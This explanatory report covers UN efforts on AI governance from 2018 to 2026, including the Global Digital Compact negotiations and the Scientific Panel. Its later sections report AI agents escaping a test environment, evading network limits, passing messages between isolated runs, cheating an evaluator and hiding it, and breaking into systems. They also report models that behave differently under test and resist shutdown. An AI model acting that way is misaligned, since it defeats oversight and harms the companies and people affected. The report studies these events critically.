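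They also named developments that might justify reopening the question: the prospect of AI systems that nobody can control or contain, the use of systems that nobody can trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence", which usually means AI far more capable than any human. They acknowledged that AI is fast and opaque enough that waiting could make a response come too late. As a safeguard, they proposed that the scientific panel watch for such developments and that governments be able to share information about incidents at the global dialogue. Member states would still decide whether to act.

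These conditions include no measurements, so governments can disagree indefinitely about whether AI has met them. After OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment in July 2026, one could reasonably argue that uncontained systems already existed. Even so, the risk management framework Guterres proposed that November would not be a treaty.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The IAEA helps countries with peaceful uses of nuclear technology, such as energy, medicine and agriculture, and in return they guarantee that they will not use it for weapons. The Advisory Body counted 182 states that had signed comprehensive safeguards agreements. The agency checks compliance through inspections and monitoring, and a state that cheats may face action by the Security Council.

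The experts saw limits to the comparison. Nuclear energy involves specific materials and well-defined processes, and governments control much of what a country needs to build a nuclear capability. "AI" is a vague term for technology with an enormous range of uses, and its most powerful forms are spread across companies and states. Nuclear weapons are also expensive to build and difficult to hide, but they expected AI weapons to be neither.

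These objections are strong for AI as a whole but weaker for frontier AI. Training the most capable models takes very large numbers of scarce chips. The Advisory Body reported that none of the world's top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models was in a developing country, and that even the richest countries and companies struggled to get enough computing power. Data centres on that scale are expensive and hard to hide. An agency could in principle track chips much as the IAEA tracks uranium, roughly as OpenAI had suggested.

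That method works less well after training ends, because a developer can copy a finished model and run it on far less hardware than training required. An inspector who knew about every large training run might still not know who had the resulting models or how they were using them.

The political difference may matter more. Comprehensive safeguards apply to states without nuclear weapons, while the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at facilities they volunteer. An AI agency that followed this pattern would leave out the countries where inspection is most needed. To cover them, it would need the United States and China to agree, and it would need something to offer in return. Governments could offer to share nuclear technology because they owned it, but companies own most of the best AI.

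The Advisory Body also considered other precedents. Countries enforce ICAO's standards by controlling access to their airports, so a plane from New York can land in Geneva without a fresh safety audit. The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, operates without a treaty. Its members review each other's performance, and a bad result damages a country's reputation with banks and investors. Neither method requires anyone to find hidden material, which makes both more promising for AI than nuclear inspection. But ICAO relies on an established network of national aviation regulators, and it deals with civilian aircraft, which are easy to tell apart from military ones in a way that civilian and military uses of general-purpose AI are not.

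### The seven recommendations and what became of them

In a September 2024 video message, *Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board’s Report ‘a Crucial Milestone’*, Guterres listed all seven of the experts' recommendations and said he fully supported them. He did not mention an agency, though he had spoken in favour of one 15 months earlier.

The table shows the position as of December 2026. The details on the fund and the network come from Guterres's opening speech at the first Global Dialogue in July 2026, as published by the United Nations.

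| Recommendation | What the Advisory Body wanted | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Independent experts who publish a yearly report, quarterly digests on AI for development, and extra reports on new risks | Exists. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, for non-military AI only, and it presented its first report in July 2026 |
| Global dialogue | Two meetings a year, where governments could also share information about serious AI incidents | Exists, but meets once a year: Geneva in 2026, New York in 2027 |
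| Standards exchange | A register of definitions and standards for evaluating AI, and a search for gaps | Guterres did not mention it when he reviewed progress in July 2026 |
| Capacity network | Linked centres that offer training, computing power and data | Forming. More than 20 states had nominated centres by July 2026 |
| Global fund | Money, computing power, data and models for countries without them | Still a proposal in July 2026, when Guterres was about to send recommendations to the General Assembly |
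| Data framework | Shared principles for AI training data, and model agreements for exchanging it | Guterres did not mention it when he reviewed progress in July 2026 |
| Small AI office | A unit in the Secretariat that reports to the Secretary-General | Exists in a broader form, as the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |

States moved fastest on the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, which needed little new money, whereas a fund cannot operate until someone pays into it. The standards exchange and the data framework also depend on organisations that Guterres does not run. The Advisory Body counted 117 AI standards from the main international standards organisations by mid-2024, and found that these organisations had not agreed on definitions of basic terms such as "fairness" and "safety". A central register would not settle those differences by itself.

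The experts' influence on the Global Digital Compact is uncertain. Their recommendations "provided inspiration" for it, according to the OECD's policy database entry *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025). But they published their final report on 19 September 2024, three days before states adopted the Compact, too late to shape a text that governments had been negotiating for months. They more plausibly influenced it through their interim report and through briefings to member states between January and April of that year.

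### Criticisms and replies

Both groups included people from the companies that any new rules would affect. On the 2018 panel, Ma ran Alibaba, Cerf worked at Google and Kira Radinsky was director of data science at eBay. The Advisory Body had members from three companies that an agency with powers of inspection would probably have inspected first: Manyika from Google, OpenAI's then chief technology officer Mira Murati, and Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer Natasha Crampton.

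The standard reply is that members served in a personal capacity, and that an expert group on AI without anyone from the leading developers would have known too little about their systems. The final report is also not especially friendly to business. It says that AI cannot be left to "the whims of markets alone" and compares the trade in training data to a "wild west". There is no sign that company employees blocked an agency, and governments' reluctance is enough to explain the outcome.

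Members serving in a personal capacity could still have financial interests. The Advisory Body's terms of reference called for a balance of gender, age, region and expertise but did not mention conflicts of interest, as the later rules for the Scientific Panel did. Gill's position raised a similar question, because he sat on the Advisory Body, and his office supplied its staff, when it proposed a new office in the Secretariat. The members argued that one office would cost less than supporting each new initiative through a different organisation.

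Another objection is that the Advisory Body paid too little attention to the dangers of frontier AI. In July 2023 Guterres had told the Security Council that the creators of generative AI were warning of "potentially catastrophic and existential risks". The experts he then appointed wrote that they did not know whether a utopian or a dystopian future was more likely, and concentrated on the near term. They knew about the issue, as one of them was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on the risk that AI could cause human extinction.

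In their defence, a report about extinction might have lost the support of the many governments whose first concern was getting access to AI at all. The members also suggested that the dialogue begin with risk thresholds and safety frameworks, which are central to frontier safety. The drawback of their choice became clear in 2026, when frontier systems began to cause serious incidents. The UN had experts to describe the problem and a meeting for discussing it, but nobody with the authority to investigate.

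Critics can also question the need for more forums. In 2019, the UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation said there were over a thousand mechanisms for digital cooperation, up from 680 in a UN count published a few years earlier. It also found that UN agencies had expanded into each other's areas of work, causing friction and confusing outsiders. The Advisory Body recommended another dialogue even though it agreed that there was "no shortage of documents and dialogues" on AI.

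*The Final Report of HLAB-AI* (2024), by Global Partners Digital, an organisation that works on digital policy and human rights, took a more favourable view of the exercise. The organisation had welcomed the Advisory Body as a possible way for the UN to coordinate a fragmented field. A UN dialogue duplicated very little for the 118 countries that were in none of the seven initiatives compared. The seven governments that were in all of them, including the United States, already had other places to discuss AI and could treat the UN as optional.

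## Getting governments to agree on a text

Only member states could create the scientific panel and the global dialogue that the Advisory Body recommended, and they did so in two rounds of negotiation. The first, on the Global Digital Compact, ended in September 2024. The second, on the details of the two bodies, ran from January to August 2025.

### From proposal to draft, 2021 to 2024

In 2020, the UN's 75th year, member states pledged to improve digital cooperation. Guterres built on this pledge by proposing the Compact in his 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*, according to Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*. AI was one of several issues he listed, along with internet access, data protection and misleading content online. He suggested the Compact could promote regulation of AI in line with shared values. In a May 2023 policy brief, he added that AI should be transparent, safe and under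 accountable human control, and offered to convene a yearly Digital Cooperation Forum to follow up, but states did not take up the forum.

Sweden and Zambia led the negotiation. After more than 20 consultations with governments and others, they issued a 17-page first draft in April 2024. The office of Guterres's technology envoy wrote the drafts on their behalf, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to July 2024* (2024), a review by the company that runs Germany's .de internet domain. If so, Guterres had more influence over the text than his formal role suggests, and the envoy's role helps explain some of the distrust. The early drafts provided for a new office in New York, under the envoy, to follow up on the Compact. Critics feared a "new empire" that would weaken the UN bodies in Geneva that already dealt with the internet.

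The goal for AI became less ambitious with successive drafts. In the zero draft (the first full version) of the UN's *Global Digital Compact*, states would "govern emerging technologies, including Artificial Intelligence, for humanity". In the next version, *Global Digital Compact* Rev. 1, they would "strengthen international governance" of these technologies. By July, *GDC Rev 3* (2024) had replaced "strengthen" with "enhance" and dropped the other emerging technologies from the goal. Enhancing governance is a weaker commitment than governing, because it can mean small improvements to whatever already exists.

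On 12 July 2024 Sweden and Zambia put this third revision under the "silence procedure", in which a text counts as agreed unless a state objects by a deadline. More than ten did, including the United States, EU members, Australia, New Zealand, Russia and the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, which negotiates together with China. DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024) reported that Western governments criticised the chapters on data and AI, and the plans for new institutions. So governments were already disputing the two AI bodies two months before the Advisory Body published its final report.

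Only governments knew exactly which passages were in dispute. The DNS Research Federation (2024), which studies the internet's naming system, complained that everyone else was "entirely blind" to the disagreements until an unofficial copy of the next draft appeared in late August.

States broke the silence on that draft too. Surasky (2024), an analyst who went through the objections, named Syria, Iran, Russia, Venezuela, Nicaragua and India as objectors. The objectors wanted the Compact to require technology companies to respect the laws of the countries where they operate, and to rule out "unilateral coercive measures", the UN's term for sanctions that one country imposes alone. They also disliked the draft's references to human rights and its condemnation of internet shutdowns, according to DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024). Surasky thought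 the sanctions demand was a tactic to weaken the process.

The paragraph that created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue was on the list of disputed passages. But most of the arguments were old ones about human rights, sovereignty and who gets to take part, which states were now repeating over AI. Surasky found that money was not a major obstacle by this stage. In *Global Digital Compact*, a policy brief for the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, Narayanan (2025) called financing a key point throughout the talks. The two accounts are compatible, because the late August draft had already settled the question of AI funding in favour of likely donors. It asked Guterres for "voluntary" financing options, where the previous version had not included the word "voluntary".

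### Russia's amendment

Leaders were due to adopt the Compact, as part of the wider Pact for the Future, at the Summit of the Future in New York on 22 September 2024. That morning Russia proposed an amendment to the Pact, with sponsors including Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea and Syria. The amendment would have added a paragraph repeating the Charter's rule that the UN "shall not intervene" in states' domestic affairs. The paragraph did not mention AI, but reopening the Pact could have prevented leaders from adopting either text.

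The Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African countries, responded with a motion that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. The German liberal Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024) gives the vote on this motion as 143 in favour, 7 against and 15 abstentions. Russia, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Sudan and Syria voted against. China, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that abstained.

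Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024) describes the 143 as voting against the amendment, but they voted to take no action, which meant deciding not to vote on the amendment at all, so nobody had to vote against a principle in the Charter. It probably also helped that the motion came from Africa, since Russia was accusing "Western countries" of trying to impose new obligations.

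The Assembly then adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote. A day later, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergey Vershinin said that provisions without consensus "do not impose any obligations on the Russian Federation", according to Africanews' *Russia declines to support UN's Pact for the Future* (2024). None of the provisions were legally binding on any country, including those that everyone supported. China publicly welcomed the Compact despite its abstention.

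### What states promised on AI

The Compact's AI chapter and the related passages elsewhere in the text use several verbs, and they differ a good deal in strength.

| Verb | What it applies to |
|---|---|
| "Commit to" | Creating the Scientific Panel and starting the Global Dialogue |
| "Will" | Assessing where AI is heading, making national approaches more compatible, helping with capacity-building, and promoting transparency, accountability and human oversight |
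| "Request" | The Assembly's President to start talks on the details of the two bodies, and Guterres to propose voluntary ways to pay for capacity-building |
| "Call on" | Standards organisations to cooperate on AI standards, and technology companies to counter harm from AI-generated content, for example by labelling it |

Only the two "commit to" clauses have results that anyone can check, such as whether the UN has a scientific panel. States said that the Panel should promote scientific understanding through "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments" and have a geographically balanced membership. They left everything else about it, including its size and how to appoint its members, to the next negotiation.

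The "will" clauses are closer to statements of intent. States undertook to "assess the future directions and implications of AI systems", but did not say how often they would do so, or how they would respond if an assessment was alarming. They undertook to make their approaches compatible by sharing good practice, which leaves each government free to keep its own rules. They recognised the need for a risk-based approach to AI, without saying which risks were too great to accept.

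"Call on" is weaker still, because it passes the task to organisations that did not negotiate the Compact and are not bound by it. The Compact uses this phrase for companies. It does not oblige developers to test models, report accidents or allow inspections, and it does not oblige governments to require these things, so a company could train a dangerous model and tell nobody without breaching the Compact.

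It also has no means of enforcement apart from the planned review, and it covers only non-military technology. States had clashed over military uses during the negotiations. They addressed military AI elsewhere in the Pact for the Future, agreeing to keep assessing its risks and to continue existing talks on autonomous weapons.

Opinions of the Compact depended partly on what people had hoped for. Narayanan called it the first truly multilateral instrument to address digital governance comprehensively. A researcher named Gillwald thought some of the compromises had made it less effective, according to TechCentral, a South African technology news site. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation found that the text grew vaguer on human rights from one draft to the next. But *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, counted the inclusion of human rights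 law as a win for Western governments, because Russia and China had wanted states to have full control over their own internet.

Some critics would have preferred no text that year. DENIC reported that Konstantinos Komaitis, Fiona Alexander and others argued in the summer of 2024 that a bad compact could do more harm than good, and that states could leave the contentious parts to a review of internet policy already planned for 2025. Waiting would probably have been a mistake for AI. By the time that review began, the United States had a new administration much more hostile to UN work on AI, and a promise to create the two bodies would have been harder to get.

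### Was it the first universal agreement?

On the day states adopted the Compact, Guterres called it the first "truly universal agreement" on AI. He repeated the claim a year later in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting* (Guterres, 2025).

The General Assembly had already adopted two resolutions on AI. On 21 March 2024, six months before the Compact, it adopted a US-led resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, with more than 120 co-sponsors. In it, states called on each other to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law, which is more specific than most of the Compact. On 1 July the Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on capacity-building, with more than 140 co-sponsors. Both passed without a vote, and the two rival powers supported each other's texts. Like the Compact, both resolutions exclude military AI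 and are not binding.

"Universal" also overstates support for the Compact. Russia and Argentina dissociated themselves from it, according to CEPA. A government that dissociates itself does not block the text, but puts on record that it does not consider itself part of the agreement.

The Compact differed from the earlier resolutions in its two "commit to" clauses. The American and Chinese resolutions encouraged governments to cooperate and set goals for them, but created no permanent UN body where they would do it. Guterres could more accurately have called the Compact the first agreement by the UN's whole membership to build institutions for AI. That would have been a narrower claim, but it is harder to get governments to agree on a lasting institution than on a set of principles.

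### Eight months on the details

Costa Rica and Spain led the second negotiation, which began on 17 January 2025. The UN's *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists 12 sessions with governments and two with everyone else. The negotiation produced General Assembly resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025.

Under the zero draft of 19 March, Guterres would appoint 20 experts to run the Scientific Panel, and the Assembly would elect another 40 people, with equal numbers of seats for each region, to advise them. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), negotiators proposed in May that a 20-member committee choose a single panel of 40, and that a new "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary body of the Assembly, meet twice a year to discuss the panel's work. By 4 June negotiators had dropped both the committee and the plenary, and Guterres would instead recommend all 40 members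 to the Assembly.

The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and six other organisations had criticised the two-layer design in *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), warning that the elected committee might "mediate or neutralise" the experts' findings. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) addressed a similar tension, drawing on lessons from nuclear proliferation, aviation and climate change to suggest a design that would balance scientific rigour and political legitimacy. The final structure is simpler, with no second committee to edit the scientists' findings. It lets Guterres propose the whole list of experts but removes his power to appoint the leading ones alone.

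The Panel's task became narrower. In March, it was to assess the "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts" of AI and to identify biases in models. The International Chamber of Commerce, which represents business, asked negotiators to make clear that the Panel would not do new research and to remove the reference to model biases (ICC, 2025). The final text has the Panel "synthesizing and analysing existing research" and does not mention model biases. It also omits "capabilities", which the ICC had kept in its suggested wording. This was a loss for anyone who wanted the UN to track what frontier AI can do, although the Panel can still cover capabilities when it discusses risks.

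Some provisions became stronger. The 4 June draft only "encouraged" candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. By 24 June the draft required them to disclose conflicts and to continue doing so after their appointment, as ARTICLE 19 and its allies had asked. Negotiators also added open-source AI and access to high-performance computing to the Dialogue's topics in June. The computing clause matched the Group of 77's main demand, which was for more help with capacity-building.

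### Whether the Dialogue could lead to rules

The hardest question was what the Global Dialogue should produce. The answer changed in every draft, including the second, third and fourth revisions (UN, 2025).

| Version | What governments would produce |
|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | No joint text, only a summary by the two co-chairs |
| First revision, 15 May | A declaration on AI governance for the General Assembly to adopt |
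| Second revision, 4 June | A chapter on AI governance in the 2027 review of the Compact |
| Third revision, 24 June | A separate resolution on AI governance before that review |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | A declaration of "common understandings", after formal negotiations |
| Final text, 26 August | "Common understandings", after consultations |

A resolution on AI governance would not have been binding either, but governments would have had to negotiate every line, and it would have become the Assembly's official position. A "common understanding" can be a short list of topics that everyone agrees are important. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025) calls the last change, from negotiations to consultations, the most significant difference between the fourth revision and the final text, and says the proposed resolution had been contentious.

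Business and civil society both opposed using the Dialogue for negotiations. ICC wanted non-binding outcomes so that the Dialogue would not become "drawn into negotiations over wording of text". ARTICLE 19 and its allies argued that governments should not use the Dialogue to negotiate further regulation, because other UN bodies were already working on it. They also feared that governments would control the process. By contrast, the Group of 77 (2025) listed "a clear outcome for the dialogue" among its priorities in its statement on the day of adoption.

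The published drafts do not show which delegation asked for what, so they cannot prove who brought about the final change. The timing suggests that it was needed to reach agreement. On 17 July the two ambassadors in charge, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), put the fourth revision under silence procedure and gave governments until one o'clock the next afternoon to object. A fifth revision followed on 1 August, so somebody had presumably objected. The UN's *Letter from the President of the General Assembly* (2025) accompanied the final draft in mid-August, and states adopted the draft a week later.

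The concession delayed the process as well as weakening the text. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, will hold the consultations, so the first Dialogue could end only with a summary by its co-chairs. Guterres will have left office before governments try to agree on priorities. Still, the compromise preserved the two institutions, which would not exist if the resolution had failed, and a later Assembly can give them more to do.

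In *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*, Rahimi-Midani (2025), an environmental scientist who runs an AI company, called the resolution a milestone but worried that it lacked accountability and enforcement. He also complained that outsiders had only two short sessions in eight months, which is consistent with the UN's own timetable. Outsiders still had some success through written comments. Negotiators replaced the phrase "intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder platform", which both ICC and ARTICLE 19 had criticised, with wording that ICC had suggested. They also moved the first full Dialogue from New York to Geneva, which civil society groups had wanted because of the risks for activists travelling to the United States. ARTICLE 19 and its allies were less successful on human rights. The subject became one of the Dialogue's topics, but the UN's human rights office received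 no defined role.

### What the consensus was worth

Guterres called the resolution a "pathbreaking milestone" that showed states' commitment to build on the Compact, according to the UN's *Secretary-General Welcomes General Assembly Decision to Establish New Mechanisms* (2025). The EU's representative said it sent "a strong signal to the world" that the UN was still relevant. Both drew broad conclusions from the fact that no state had asked for a vote.

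Governments can adopt a text by consensus and still disagree widely about what it means. Iran said that the selection of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", Rahimi-Midani reported, while the EU praised the Panel's scientific independence. In its statement, China pointed to its own plan for a separate international organisation on AI. The Group of 77 joined the consensus but warned that its flexibility did not mean it was willing to give up its priorities.

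The United States' position was the most ambiguous. It was willing to stand alone, as it did that same morning over the text on former Soviet states, but it let the AI resolution pass. The resolution committed it to very little, and the final text asked for no new money from the UN budget.

In February 2026, when Guterres submitted his list of 40 experts for the artificial intelligence panel, the United States asked for a recorded vote, according to the UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, over strong American objections, Newsday (2026) reported. The other 74 of the 193 member states abstained or did not vote.

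## Setting up the scientific panel

The February 2026 vote ended a search that had begun the previous September. Guterres needed 40 people whom governments would accept and other scientists would respect. The Panel then had less than four months between its first meeting and the start of July, when its report to governments was due. It met that deadline, and in September it added a brief on loss of control, which is when people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

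### Choosing 40 people from 2,600 applications

The open call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Candidates filled in a form and emailed a CV of up to three pages, according to the UN's *Open Call for Candidates*. The work is unpaid. The UN wanted experts on AI itself, on its uses in fields such as medicine and farming, and on related subjects such as ethics, law and economic effects. It promised "due consideration" to government nominees, who had to submit the same form as everyone else.

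The UN received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General* on the appointments. On 4 February 2026 Guterres and his technology envoy, Gill, told journalists that the list was ready, with roughly one in 65 applicants on it. Guterres called the Panel the "first global, fully independent scientific body" for closing the gap in knowledge about AI, as reported in Global Issues' *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (2026).

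The Panel has 19 women and 21 men. China, Germany and the United States have two members each, the most the founding resolution allows, and 34 other countries have one each. The table sorts them by the UN's regional groups, using the member list in the first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026).

| Regional group | Members |
|---|---|
| Western Europe and others (including the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye) | 15 |
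| Asia and the Pacific | 10 |
| Africa | 8 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 |

An equal split, which negotiators had considered for an elected group of experts in March 2025, would have given each region eight seats. Western countries have nearly twice that many, and Latin America and the Caribbean have half as many. The membership is still very broad compared with the AI industry. Institutions in the United States and China produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models that the Panel counted for 2025, but the two countries together have four of its 40 seats.

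Members serve in a personal capacity and have made the disclosures that the founding resolution requires. As UN "experts on mission", they have also each promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. All 40 terms end on 11 February 2029, so unless states change the rules, Guterres's successor will propose the next list.

### The objections to the list

The General Assembly voted on 12 February. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 countries did not vote. The UN record of the meeting does not include a reason for Paraguay's vote.

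The American representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Her recorded objection was to the Panel itself, not to any of its 40 members. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and stay away from technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

Part of that argument is weak. She accused the UN of trying to "regulate or stifle" technology, but the Panel has no power to regulate. A more plausible worry is that other governments could use the Panel's findings to justify regulating American companies. But the Panel had the same mandate in August 2025, when the United States let the founding resolution pass without a vote.

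Ukraine supported the Panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert nominated by Russia, saying the expert had close links to Russian institutions and helped to manage a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject one name without withholding support from the other 39. This arrangement gives the Secretary-General more influence over the Panel's membership, since a government that dislikes one or two candidates will usually accept them to get the rest.

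China, which supported the Panel, also wanted it to treat capacity-building as a core issue. The United Kingdom, another supporter, asked the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. The founding resolution had left nearly all of this open.

### What the Panel may and may not do

At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and is one of the best-known scientists warning about AI risks. Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-founded the news site Rappler and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

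The Panel must write a yearly report for the Global Dialogue. It may also write thematic briefs on any subject within its mandate, set up working groups, consult outside experts informally, and update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Its findings do not need approval from governments or UN officials.

The Panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its members can write, for example, that nobody has a reliable way to control highly autonomous AI, but they are not supposed to tell governments to license or ban it. The Panel also cannot set standards or enforce rules.

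In their first report, the members came close to the limit on policy advice. They wrote that AI agents (systems that can plan and act with little supervision) are a change that "demands action". They suggested that Guterres's proposed Global Fund on AI "may help" poorer countries, and called a UN-based platform a "promising option" for talks between governments and AI developers. The wording is cautious but favours ideas the UN's leadership was already promoting.

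UN staff were also closely involved. Gill coordinates the Panel's secretariat, nine people from UN agencies and departments were rapporteurs for the first report, and three from the United Nations University helped with drafting and editing. The drafters answered to the Panel on content, and the UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work. But Oweke says in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments had wanted the UN to handle only administration and logistics. Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, represented the main bloc of developing countries in the UN's AI negotiations.

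The limit applies to the Panel, not to what its members say elsewhere. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio called for licensing frontier AI when he briefed the Security Council on 23 September 2026. He was free to do so because members serve in a personal capacity, but many listeners probably took it as a policy recommendation from the co-chair of a UN panel.

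### The first report

The Panel released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, after meeting once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The report represents a "broad consensus", which means that members did not have to agree with every point. They mainly warned that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do.

They relied on standard tests and studies by others to assess the speed of progress. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. One study found that the length of software tasks leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months.

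Most of their evidence on safeguards concerned how little outsiders can check. Developers largely design the safety tests for their own systems, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. Some models can recognise a test and behave differently during it. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The members wrote that, for now, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

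The International AI Safety Report concluded that governments face an "evidence dilemma". Acting now means relying on thin evidence, but waiting for more may leave them too late to act. The dilemma is real, but it doesn't show which decisions can wait. A rule requiring companies to report accidents imposes little burden if the danger turns out to be small, and it produces some of the missing evidence. Governments would need much stronger evidence to justify halting development.

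The members were more positive about AI built for a single task. In India, AI helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, and the screening worked because an existing care network treated those who needed treatment. Design mattered in a trial with almost a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on mathematics practice than students without AI, but worse in a later assessment. With a tutor that gave hints and guided them step by step, practice scores improved by 127% and the harm to later assessment scores was smaller.

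Much of the report is about people the industry serves badly. In Tigrinya, a language spoken by 7 to 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". The members also described AI-generated sexual images of children and chatbots that encouraged suicidal users.

On jobs, they compared American and Danish data. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI showed a relative fall of roughly 15%, while the Danish data showed almost no effect. They took this as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only one age group, which may explain some of the difference.

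### Gaps and signs of haste

The report's most obvious omission is war, which the Panel's mandate excludes, so it covers AI that finds flaws in civilian software but not AI that chooses military targets. The members also wrote that researchers could not yet show whether productivity gains on individual tasks would add up to growth across an economy. They cited studies showing that AI lowers the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but could not say how large the danger is in practice.

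They were also reluctant to name people and companies involved in harm. The passage on a 14-year-old boy who died after long conversations with a chatbot does not name the company that made the chatbot. Another passage describes fake phone calls in the voice of "a sitting Head of State" without saying which one. Leaving out names may have made it easier for 40 people from 37 countries to agree, but it makes the report less useful to a regulator who wants to know which products have caused trouble.

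A small inconsistency suggests that the members worked quickly. In the main text, they wrote that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had jobs that did not exist in 1940. In the executive summary, they wrote "over 60% of jobs", gave the starting year as 1945, and did not mention the United States. The error does not affect the report's conclusions, but ministers are more likely to read the summary than the rest.

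Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, made the broader criticism that the Panel's definition of AI, which describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", leaves out the people who design and train them. Salvaggio argued that governments could repeat this omission in their policies. The criticism fits the definition better than the report as a whole. The Panel's members blamed design and deployment decisions for much of the harm, as Salvaggio acknowledged, and wrote a chapter on the few firms that build frontier AI.

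### The brief on loss of control

The Panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026, the day before Guterres's final address to the General Assembly. It covered the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test environment and their attack on Hugging Face.

*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, summarises what the agents did between May and July without a human directing the individual steps. They got around restrictions on their network access and exchanged messages between test runs that were supposed to stay separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into parts of both companies' systems.

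The members attributed the behaviour partly to how developers train AI. During training, a system receives a numerical reward for good results, and it can learn to get the reward without doing what its developers wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking when the system exploits a flaw in the scoring, and reward tampering when it interferes with the scoring itself. A more capable system can find more of these loopholes and is better at hiding their use.

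Bengio said researchers had long expected loss of control to require a goal that conflicts with human intentions, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that permits it. All three were present in this case "in a real system, not a laboratory", according to *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release for the brief.

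Developers stopped the agents, so this was at most a partial and temporary loss of control. The members accepted that, and did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. They argued that stopping these agents is weak evidence that developers could stop more capable ones, which might understand the safeguards and plan around them. That seems right, but the incident is also weak evidence that future agents will escape for good, since the companies can repair the weaknesses it exposed.

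The Panel used stronger language in the press release, saying that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". One incident alone cannot establish that, but the members also drew on wider research. They then described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle dangerous failures, for example through incident reporting and independent scrutiny. In keeping with their mandate, they presented these as options without recommending any.

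Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the Panel had treated a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery. They argued that governments already have a well-tested remedy in corporate liability, which holds companies responsible for harm they cause. They also questioned why the Panel had chosen this incident for its first brief, and criticised the Panel as opaque.

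The Panel acknowledged OpenAI's part in the incident, writing in its press release that the "immediate lesson" was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. The two explanations are compatible, because a company can be careless about containing an agent that has learned to deceive. Liability would give companies a reason to be more careful, but not a method for training an agent that does not hide what it is doing. Tucker and colleagues have a stronger argument about emphasis. A government that sees the incident mainly as a research problem may wait for researchers to solve it, when it could already hold the company responsible.

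### Ties to companies and donors

Four of the Panel's 40 members have their main job at a large American technology company, and Oweke doubted that the Panel could keep out the industry's influence. In September 2026, Ahmed reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had also financed the leading AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic.

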